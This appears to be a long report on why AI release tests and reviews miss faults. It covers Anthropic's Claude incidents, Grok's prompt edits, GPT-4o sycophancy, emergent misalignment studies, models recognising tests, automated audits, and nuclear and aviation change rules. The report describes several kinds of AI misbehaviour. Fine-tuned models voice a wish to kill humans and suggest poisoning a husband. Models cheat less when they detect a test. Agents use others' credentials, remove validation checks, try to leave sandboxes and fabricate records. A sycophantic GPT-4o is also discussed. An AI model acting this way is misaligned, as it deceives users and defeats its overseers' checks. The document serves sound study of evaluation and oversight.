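The token-selection fault began with a fix for an earlier bug. Anthropic's models computed token probabilities at 16-bit precision, but the compiler, which translates code for the chips, moved some steps to 32 bits. The mismatch could produce conflicting results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from the selection. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different bug. A shortcut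 for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug could also appear or disappear depending on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools.

Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and releases them first to small "canary" groups. It said this process failed partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so benchmark scores barely changed. It also said that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read when they tried to reproduce a complaint.

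Users noticed the problem first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. On 29 August a routine change in load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints spiked that day, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the change. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests rose from 0.8% when the fault began to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the routing fault began, Anthropic reported in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes.

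The routing fault affected users unevenly, which averages did not show. About 30% of Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Routing was "sticky", so someone who reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again. On Google's cloud service, the fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. Two customers could therefore give opposite but accurate reports of the same model's quality.

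Anthropic replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It added tests for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also planned tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

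Seven months later, Anthropic published another explanation, this time for problems with its coding assistant, Claude Code. It traced them to three changes, which were a lower default for reasoning effort, a change to how Claude Code handled resumed sessions, and an instruction to keep replies short.

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared to freeze. In internal tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent on most tasks but much faster. The company thought this was a worthwhile trade and explained the change to users in the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and the company restored the old default after 34 days.

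The session fault began on 26 March. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that later turns can draw on the reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic meant to save money by deleting old reasoning once when someone resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, a bug deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug also prevented Claude Code from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

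This change passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Staff had trouble reproducing the bug partly because an unrelated experiment was running on internal servers. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. Engineers took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

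The length instruction told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no declines. Anthropic released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April and removed it on 20 April, after the broader evaluation showed the 3% drop.

Users again noticed the problems before the company's tests detected them. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. Two of the changes were live together from 26 March to 7 April and affected different groups of users, which made the decline look random. None of the three changes affected the API, so a customer tracking log-probabilities there would not have detected the problems.

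Anthropic has since begun running a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has built tools that make these changes easier to review. Changes that might make the model less intelligent also get a waiting period and a gradual rollout. The company plans to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also tested its automated code reviewer on the faulty code, along with the related code needed for context. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, and the company did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

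### Grok's instructions in 2025

In February 2025, users reading Grok's system prompt found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that xAI reverted the edit as soon as people pointed it out, but he did not say how long it had been live. He also argued that the system was working as it should because anyone could read the prompts. But according to eWeek, he said code reviewers had missed the change, which suggests that a review took place and failed.

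Removing the instruction may not have restored the old behaviour. In April tests, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests xAI may have been using other controls, such as fine-tuning. Different search results could also explain the change.

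The edit of 14 May was much easier to notice. Grok's reply bot on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. New York Times reporter Aric Toler first documented the behaviour that day. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. and had circumvented the company's review process. xAI did not name the person, say exactly what the edit was or explain how it got past review. The company restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

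Less than eight weeks later, on 7 July, an update to other code that the bot relied on restored a set of discarded instructions. These included a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok echoed extremist posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In the explanation that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, xAI doesn't say what checks the update had passed. The company noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and used ablation to find the lines responsible. The update was live for 16 hours from about 11 p.m., so roughly three hours or more must have passed between the first sighting and the shutdown, despite the new monitoring team. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published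 the new prompt.

Publishing the prompts did not help in July. Willison found that the line about political correctness never appeared in xAI's published prompt history. He had earlier guessed that two other lines, both published, were the cause. He criticised xAI for updating the public copy by hand and recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

### Why the checks missed the faults

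OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it when an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. An automated test would very probably have caught the problem, because sycophancy is measurable and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company definitely should have had one. The test would have needed a fixed limit on sycophancy, because comparing the new version only with the previous one would have hidden any sycophancy the previous one already had. OpenAI would also have had to let the result block a launch. At the time, it used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop releases.

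Some edits were harmful only in combination. OpenAI gave this explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy, and Anthropic gave it for the problem with the length instruction. OpenAI tested the combined edits but did not measure sycophancy. A better test would probably have caught the problem with the length instruction, since a broader evaluation found the drop when Anthropic ran it. However, reliably detecting a 3% drop takes hundreds of cases. The token-selection fault was more unusual, because an old workaround for one bug also hid another. Removing the workaround looked like cleanup, and engineers might easily have decided that the change needed little testing.

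Other faults appeared only in a rare state. Most benchmarks start a new conversation for each question, so they never leave a coding session idle for an hour. An automated test could have caught the session fault by setting the clock forward, resuming the session and checking that Claude's store of earlier reasoning grew again with each turn instead of staying at one block. For the routing fault, a program could have searched the logs for short requests on the long-request servers. That would have been far more sensitive than measuring answer quality, since 0.8% of requests can lower an average score by at most 0.8 points even if every one fails. The compiler bug was harder to catch, but comparing the shortcut's results with an exact calculation at many batch sizes would probably have exposed it. All these tests take little time or compute, but someone has to think of the rare state in advance.

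Better tests help little when staff run them on a different build from the one customers use. The tests have to run on the public build, with the same experiments switched on or off as for customers. This would have removed one obstacle to finding the session fault, the experiment on Anthropic's internal servers, but the display change also hid the fault in most sessions of the public build. The accountancy firm has a simpler version of this problem if its staff test the tax assistant in a private copy without the live system's search tool.

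Users tend to like agreement, so training GPT-4o on their clicks made it more agreeable, and the same preference made this fault look like an improvement in the A/B test. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to use thumbs-up data in training at all. OpenAI admitted in its first explanation of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. A test could have caught the fault only by measuring something other than what users liked, such as whether the model still told them when their plans were bad.

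Release tests cannot catch an edit that bypasses them, as happened at xAI in May. Access controls can prevent such edits if the software rejects any prompt that a second person has not approved. An automatic comparison of the live prompt with the approved copy would also have flagged the May edit within minutes. In July, that comparison would have worked only if it had covered the complete text that reached the model, because the old instructions came in through other code. It would have missed the February edit if reviewers had let it through, as eWeek's report suggests. Tests of the live bot's behaviour would have detected the May edit quickly, since Grok raised South Africa in answer to almost anything. They would have detected the February edit only if somebody had thought to ask who spreads misinformation.

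None of these causes explains the lower effort default. Anthropic's tests had already shown that the model would become slightly less intelligent, but the company misjudged how much its users would mind, and a more precise test would not have corrected that misjudgement. OpenAI's decision to release was also partly a misjudgement, because its testers had already noticed something wrong. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers.

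## What human re-review finds that alarms miss, and what it misses itself

Re-review involves both rerunning the old tests and formally taking account of human judgements, such as the unease OpenAI's expert testers felt about GPT-4o.

Suppose the accountancy firm wants its tax assistant to write more like its own staff, and fine-tunes the model on 6,000 letters from its archive. The new version passes the release gate, and no alarm goes off during the staged rollout. A re-review would have five parts:

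1. Read what changed and why. The reviewers read a sample of the letters and discover that many came from a partner who liked aggressive tax schemes.
2. Ask which earlier findings the change undermines. The last review found that the assistant always warns clients about penalties. The partner gave such warnings by phone and left them out of his letters, so the old finding may no longer hold.
3. Test without a script. The reviewers talk to the assistant, follow up any odd reply and stray into subjects that have nothing to do with tax.
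4. Judge whether the firm still measures the right things. Its graders mark whether advice is legally correct, but a legal scheme can still be too risky for a small shop.
5. Decide. The head of tax approves, limits or rejects the new version, and puts her name and her reasons on record.

An alarm checks only for something chosen in advance, such as whether refusals have doubled, while a reviewer who sees an odd reply can ask a question nobody had thought of. This matters only if models change in ways that nobody would think to measure, and there is good evidence that they sometimes do.

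### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found this by accident and named it emergent misalignment in a February 2025 paper. (A misaligned model acts against the aims of the people it is meant to serve.) According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security hole. The data did not label the code as insecure.

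The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as the team expected. But when they asked it to rate its own alignment, it gave itself 40 out of 100, so they tested it further. It refused to give them a napalm recipe. Then they tried harmless questions. When they asked about its wishes, it said it wanted to kill humans who were dangerous to it. When they sent a message from a user who had had enough of their husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. GPT-4o without this training almost never gave such answers.

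A release gate that checked only whether the model refuses dangerous requests could easily have passed it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter model and saw no strong sign of it on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. A regression suite for programming might have caught the insecure code, but it would not have included questions on unrelated subjects, such as husbands.

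But human reviewers lose this advantage once someone writes the new question down. Betley's team settled on eight questions that any developer can now add to a regression suite, and automated tests can use them as well as a person can.

The effect is also less common than the first reports suggested. The often-quoted rate of 20% misaligned answers comes from those eight questions, which the team picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained versions of each model on insecure and on secure code, and counted an effect only if the insecure version did significantly worse on 240 prompts about subjects such as deception and violence. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open-weight models,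 each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping the training earlier would have avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the new skill.

Training on reckless medical advice did more damage than training on insecure code, and it misaligned all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained this way. However, some of the test prompts concerned safety and harm, so they partly measured what the training had taught directly.

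Superficial features of the data, such as reply length, also matter. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, a misaligned model seemed to recover after just 40 good examples, but most of the apparent recovery disappeared when the good replies were limited to the length of the bad ones.

*Conditional misalignment*, by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), is the most useful follow-up for re-review. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the team changed the road trip in one of those questions to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but an instruction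 to format its answers as Python strings raised the misaligned share to 22.3%. Training on 10,000 further examples of good behaviour did not remove the effect.

Someone who tested the recipe model without knowing about the fish would probably have approved it, but reading the training data might have prompted them to ask about the sea. The tax assistant's reviewers should therefore ask the standard questions and also harmless ones that resemble the partner's letters, such as questions about family trusts or moving abroad.

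Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) give this advice some quantitative support in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close 822 prompts were to the training data in the original model's internal representation. After training, the closer prompts drew more harmful replies, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Customers of a closed model can't compute that distance, but their reviewers can roughly guess it from the subject and format of the data.

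### Models that recognise a test

All this testing assumes that a model behaves the same way with reviewers as with clients. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above chance, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they notice unprompted or then behave differently.

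Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being observed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which extends tests of this to Indian languages, cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. The compliance gap is the difference between how often a model complies when it thinks it is being observed and when it thinks it isn't. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic wrote that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models, but that this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

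A small experiment from November 2026 found a much larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task on which they tended to cheat, then added a line telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and real tests are rarely so easy to recognise as tests.

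Still, the figures illustrate how test recognition can distort a comparison of versions. The new model's cheating rate was 23 points lower than the old one's without the added line and 46 points lower with it, so a regression suite that looked like a test would have doubled the apparent improvement.

A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. The models often guessed that they were in a test but misjudged its purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought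 it was about ignoring malicious instructions hidden in text. The test and real cases matched only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

These problems affect human testers as well as automated suites. If a reviewer invents a client called John Smith with a round-number income and no paperwork, the model gets the same kind of clue as it does from a badly made benchmark. OpenAI warns that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so reviewers can't assume that last year's scenarios still work. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a new model's alignment because the model so often remarked on being tested. Reviewers can reduce the problem by using real past cases, sending them through the live system, and reading a sample of conversations with actual clients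 where the law and the clients' agreements allow it.

### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The review article *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

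| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from a computer, not how often a real product is wrong. But the effect is very large, and experience reduced it without eliminating it.

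A reviewer of the tax assistant faces a similar risk when the first page of the file reports that the new version passed every test. The most likely mistake is an omission error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines as failing to act because the software did not prompt the user to act. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check, and that the system's explanations do not reliably help. The firm could have its reviewers test the assistant and write down their opinion before they see the scores. This would probably help, although Dratsch's team did not try it.

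People can do much better than the radiologists did. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with a language model called AMIE. They judged that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations. They usually spotted the hallucinations, and cases handled with AMIE's help had fewer errors overall. The cardiologists knew they were overseeing the model, which may have made them more alert.

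Reviewers also disagree, as the two in the *DART* study sometimes did even though they were grading the same replies. In open-ended testing, each reviewer asks different questions, so two careful people may report different findings. Each sees only a small part of what the system does, so both can miss a rare fault, as can the first stage of a rollout. A reviewer can also ask the right question and still miss the fault by chance. Someone who asked the recipe model about the fishing trip ten times would have had a 40% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

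Reading more replies helps until the reader gets tired. The hospital studies of alarm fatigue are only indirect evidence of this, since reading transcripts is different work from answering alarms. Careful reading can also miss a fault that appears only in an unusual state, as human code review missed the caching fault in Claude Code.

A company under commercial pressure can overrule a review that correctly found a problem. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi summarizes how Anthropic assesses a new model's capabilities. Evaluators run the tests, an internal team of critics reviews them, the Responsible Scaling Officer receives the result, and the chief executive decides. thezvi also notes that Opus 4.6 came only two months after Opus 4.5. The critics are a safeguard, but the person who makes the final decision is also responsible for the company's sales, and a short release cycle leaves less time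 for unscripted testing. OpenAI's handling of its GPT-4o testers suggests that a vague warning is especially easy to overrule when a launch is ready.

### Automated behavioural audits

An AI reviewer doesn't tire and can hold thousands of conversations in the time a person needs for a few. In an automated behavioural audit, one model tests another. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Petri, a widely applicable tool for such audits. A researcher specifies a concern, for example that the target model deceives users. An auditor model then invents scenarios, plays the user, makes up the results of tool calls and adapts its questions over many turns. Another model usually scores the transcripts.

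Developers already rely on such audits. Based on its automated audit, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date in July 2026. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that blocked them, trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and fabricating records without telling the user.

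These results weaken the claim that re-review needs people because only people can ask new questions. An auditor model can also follow up an odd reply, and it can pursue many more unproductive leads than a person can. With access to the tax assistant's training letters, it might well generate questions about family trusts.

Its judgement of the replies is less certain. In Li and colleagues' work on representational distance, human and GPT-5.4 scores for the harmfulness of 200 replies had a rank correlation of 0.60. Scores by different AI models agreed with each other about as well. This level of agreement is enough to detect a trend over hundreds of replies, but it leaves plenty of disagreement about individual ones. A scorer can also be consistent without being accurate. When Schreiber and Goldstein had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the same replies again, 94% of the scores were identical, yet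 its kappa with another model was only 0.65.

Closer agreement is possible on a well-defined task. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model's ratings of answers to surgical patients' questions came close to physicians' ratings. The same paper warns that when one AI system evaluates another, the two may make the same mistakes. This can happen even when the judge doesn't favour related models, and such favouritism seems to be a smaller problem than it was. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, telling recent Claude models that Claude had written a transcript raised the scores they gave it by less than 0.2 points out of 10.

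All these figures compare scores for the same replies. They don't show whether an audit would find the same faults as a good human reviewer, because that depends on what each of them asks. *ANCHOR* reports that existing auditors asked to play a malicious user seeking catastrophic harm either refuse or fail to draw out the harmful behaviour, which makes the target look safer than it is. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that results can also depend on the material the auditor is given. In its experiments, all the auditors got the same written instructions and differed only in whether they also had a real codebase, transcripts or nothing extra. A firm that gave its auditor better material for the new version than for the old one might mistake the effect of that material for drift.

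Audit results also depend on the auditors' access and resources, and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use, according to OpenAI, as reported in РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. Target models may also recognise that they are being audited. In Anthropic's own analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored high for test awareness that shaped one of the model's choices, up from 36% or less for three earlier models (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The system card gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

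For now, automated audits are best used alongside people. Another Anthropic system card combines its automated audit with reports from pilot users and a review of the training data.

Auditors will probably improve and may come to find more faults than any human reviewer. Suppose one told the accountancy firm that the new assistant recommends an aggressive scheme in 2% of conversations about trusts, and that clients understand its letters much better than before. The firm would still have to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable. That depends on how much risk its clients have agreed to take, what a mistake would cost them and what the firm wants to be known for, and further testing can't settle any of these.

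Someone also has to be accountable for the decision. If a client is fined, he can complain to the head of tax, his lawyer can question her, and the firm can dismiss her. None of this works on an auditor model, and it doesn't work well on a committee whose members can blame each other. The firm should therefore name the head of tax as the person responsible before the review starts and give her the power to refuse the change.

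## How nuclear plants and aircraft makers decide whether a change needs new approval

The accountancy firm can choose which changes to its tax assistant need a re-review. A US nuclear operator also makes the first decision about each change to its plant, but it must apply a test set by federal law. Section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59) lets the operator go ahead without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change stays close enough to the safety analysis behind the plant's licence.

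The operator keeps that analysis in a document called the final safety analysis report. It describes the plant's equipment and procedures, the accidents the designers considered, and the calculations showing the plant could withstand them. Although the report is called final, the operator has to update it as the plant changes.

### The steps of the nuclear rule

An operator that wants to replace a cooling pump, for example, goes through four steps:

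1. Screen the change. The official text, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, covers changes that affect a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that it will work. A pump that starts more slowly would count, but a new coat of paint would not.
2. Evaluate it. If the change counts, engineers answer eight questions about it in writing.
3. Apply for a licence amendment if the answer to any question is yes, or if the change would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. The NRC then notifies the public, who can request a hearing, and its staff review the change before the operator may make it.
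4. Keep records and report. If every answer is no, the operator may make the change. It must keep its written evaluation of a change to the plant until the licence ends, and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months.

Most changes never get past the first step. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), operators carried out about 475 screenings a year for each reactor but only about five written evaluations. A mistake in screening is therefore serious, since nobody then asks the eight questions, which are whether the change would:

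1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction;
3. make the consequences of an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. make a different type of accident possible;
6. make possible a malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
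7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel;
8. depart from the report's methods of calculation.

The question about calculation methods is meant to stop an operator from making a worse plant look just as safe by switching to a more generous method. The operator may adjust part of a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same. It may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the intended application.

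### How much is "minimal"

Before 1999 the rule required approval if a change might increase the probability or consequences of an accident at all, and the NRC and the industry disagreed about how literally to read this. The 1999 version allows minimal increases without approval but doesn't define "minimal" with a number. Operators rely on NEI 96-07, a guide by the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). The NRC endorsed the guide in 2000.

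The guide mostly relies on engineering judgement to determine whether a change increases the frequency of accidents more than minimally. It is more precise about component malfunctions, where an increase is more than minimal if it more than doubles the calculated likelihood. Consequences are measured as radiation doses. A change may raise the calculated dose from an accident by at most a tenth of the gap between the operator's current figure and the regulatory limit.

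Suppose the calculated dose is 5 rem and the limit is 25. One change may add a tenth of the gap, or 2 rem. The next change starts from 7 rem and may add 1.8, because the rule treats earlier changes as part of the updated report. After ten changes of the largest permitted size, the calculated dose would be about 18 rem, although no single change was more than minimal. For many accidents, the NRC's review plan sets a lower ceiling, which would stop the series earlier. Small changes can accumulate in the same way when reviewers compare a system only with last month's version.

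The NRC could notice such a build-up by reading the operators' periodic reports and the updated safety reports together, but it often didn't. The Inspector General looked at 21 recent updates and found that NRC project managers had reviewed only five within the required 90 days and had reviewed nine after more than a year. Only two of the reviews mentioned the operator's list of changes made under 50.59. One manager thought another group read those lists, and a second thought regional inspectors used them for something else.

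In July 2026 the NRC proposed relaxing the rule. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let operators use quantitative risk results to show that a change makes an accident or malfunction no more than minimally more likely. It would also let them change calculation methods without the NRC review now required, if they adopt an acceptable programme for checking their models and estimating the uncertainty. NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The first proposal could make decisions more consistent. The second would remove an outside check on calculations, where San Onofre's problems began.

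### Digital equipment

Software is hard to fit into these questions because identical copies can fail together. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps with separate analogue controllers, and its safety report assumes that if one controller fails, the other pump keeps running. The operator replaces both controllers with digital ones that run the same program. Each new controller may be more reliable than the one it replaced, but one bug could now stop both pumps, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

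The industry did not want the risk of a shared bug to mean that every digital upgrade needed a full evaluation. In a draft of Appendix D, the part of NEI 96-07 on digital changes, NEI (2016) said that operators are not required to treat a digital change as adverse at the screening stage. They have to look at what the particular change does. NRC guidance from 2018 then let operators use a "qualitative assessment" to show that failure is sufficiently unlikely, as NEI's *Industry readying for digital upgrades of safety-related instrumentation and control systems* describes. The assessment considers the equipment's design, the quality of the process that produced it and its record in use. If these show that a shared bug is unlikely enough, the operator doesn't have to treat the loss of both pumps as a new possibility.

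The NRC and NEI disagreed about what to do when the safety report contains no analysis to compare with. An early version of Appendix D implied that a malfunction could have a "different result" only if an existing safety analysis covered it. On that reading, an operator could avoid the sixth question because nobody had analysed the failure. The NRC rejected this argument in its reply to public comments, and NEI submitted a revised appendix in May 2020. The NRC endorsed the revision, with additions, in *RG 1.187, Rev. 2*.

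### San Onofre

Southern California Edison ran two reactors at San Onofre, north of San Diego. Each reactor had two steam generators, which are heat exchangers about 20 metres tall. Hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them. If a tube leaks, radioactive water gets past one of the plant's barriers.

The original generators were wearing out, so Edison ordered four replacements from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. They were the same height as the originals, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, a different tube alloy and redesigned bars to limit vibration. In 2006 Edison told the NRC that it would install them under 50.59. This was normal practice. The Inspector General counted 53 plants that had replaced their steam generators under the rule since 1989, only six of which had first obtained an amendment.

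Edison obtained amendments for some related technical specifications, including the criteria for inspecting and repairing tubes, but concluded that the generators themselves did not need an amendment. In 2009, an NRC inspection team checked the Unit 2 evaluation as one of 35 sampled items and raised no objection.

On 31 January 2012, 11 months after workers finished installing Unit 3's new generators, a generator tube leaked and operators shut the reactor down. The estimated dose to a member of the public was 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100. The greater concern was that more than 100 other tubes had worn by rubbing against each other, and eight failed pressure tests. In June 2013 Edison announced that it would close both reactors for good.

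*Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) traced the tube wear to a design error that made conditions inside the generators harsher than the designers expected. Flowing water and steam made the tubes vibrate until they touched. In a press release, the NRC blamed inadequate computer modelling. It cited Edison for failing to verify the design, a violation of low to moderate safety significance at Unit 3.

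Inspectors also found that the 50.59 evaluation mishandled Edison's switch from one computer program, ANSYS, to another, ABAQUS. Edison treated the switch as an adjustment to its existing method, when it should have asked whether the NRC had approved the new method for this application. The NRC called this a minor violation because it believed the switch would never have needed approval. The Inspector General disagreed with that reasoning because the inspectors had relied on approvals for "similar" applications at other plants, while the rule requires approval for the "intended" application. The Inspector General also reported that the screening omitted changes to at least 14 other calculation methods.

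NRC officials disagreed about whether Edison had needed an amendment. The leader of the inspection team and a regional deputy administrator thought it had not, based on what the inspectors had sampled. The acting head of the NRC's reactor office said he could not decide because of gaps in the paperwork. A former regional deputy administrator believed that Edison should have applied, and that the NRC would not have approved such a flawed design. The Inspector General concluded that nobody could be sure the 2009 inspection had reached the right answer.

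Dapas and colleagues, writing for the NRC staff five months later, were more confident. They said that the inspectors had found Edison's conclusion consistent with the rule, that the rule was adequate, and that the paperwork faults had no bearing on the leak. They were probably right that correcting the paperwork would not by itself have revealed the design error. But an amendment might have made a difference, because NRC specialists would have studied the design before installation and might have questioned the flow calculations. The former deputy administrator, however, gave his opinion after the tubes had failed, when the flaw was much easier to see.

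Dapas and colleagues also found a misleading sentence in NEI 96-07, which Edison had quoted in its evaluations. An operator could take it to mean that a revised calculation method only had to give results similar to those of the previous revision. The rule requires a comparison with the method in the safety report, which might be several revisions older. The sentence didn't cause the leak, but it would have allowed calculation methods to drift. San Onofre's safety report was also a poor baseline. The former deputy administrator said regional staff had noticed that it omitted many changes made to the steam generators over 25 years.

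Before deciding to close the plant, Edison tried to restart Unit 2, whose tubes had less of this wear. It had committed to a list of actions, which the NRC confirmed in a letter, and proposed running the reactor at no more than 70% power for up to 150 days before inspecting the tubes again. In May 2013 a licensing board ruled that the NRC's way of deciding on the restart amounted to a licence amendment. The Commission later vacated the ruling as moot because the plant was closing, which left unsettled when a restart after a fault needs the same approval as a change.

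### Changes to an approved aircraft design

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that wants to alter the design must classify the change under 14 CFR 21.93. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major, apart from special categories for noise and emissions.

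A manufacturer can approve a minor change, such as a new reading light, using a method the FAA has accepted, without first sending the agency its data. For a major change, such as a new engine, it must show with tests and analysis that the changed aircraft meets the airworthiness rules. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

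The manufacturer must also find out which year's rules apply, because safety standards may have become stricter since the original certificate. Under the changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, the change and the areas it affects normally have to meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies. There are exceptions:

- The change is not significant.
- An area is not affected by the change.
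- Meeting the newer standard would add little to safety or would be impractical.

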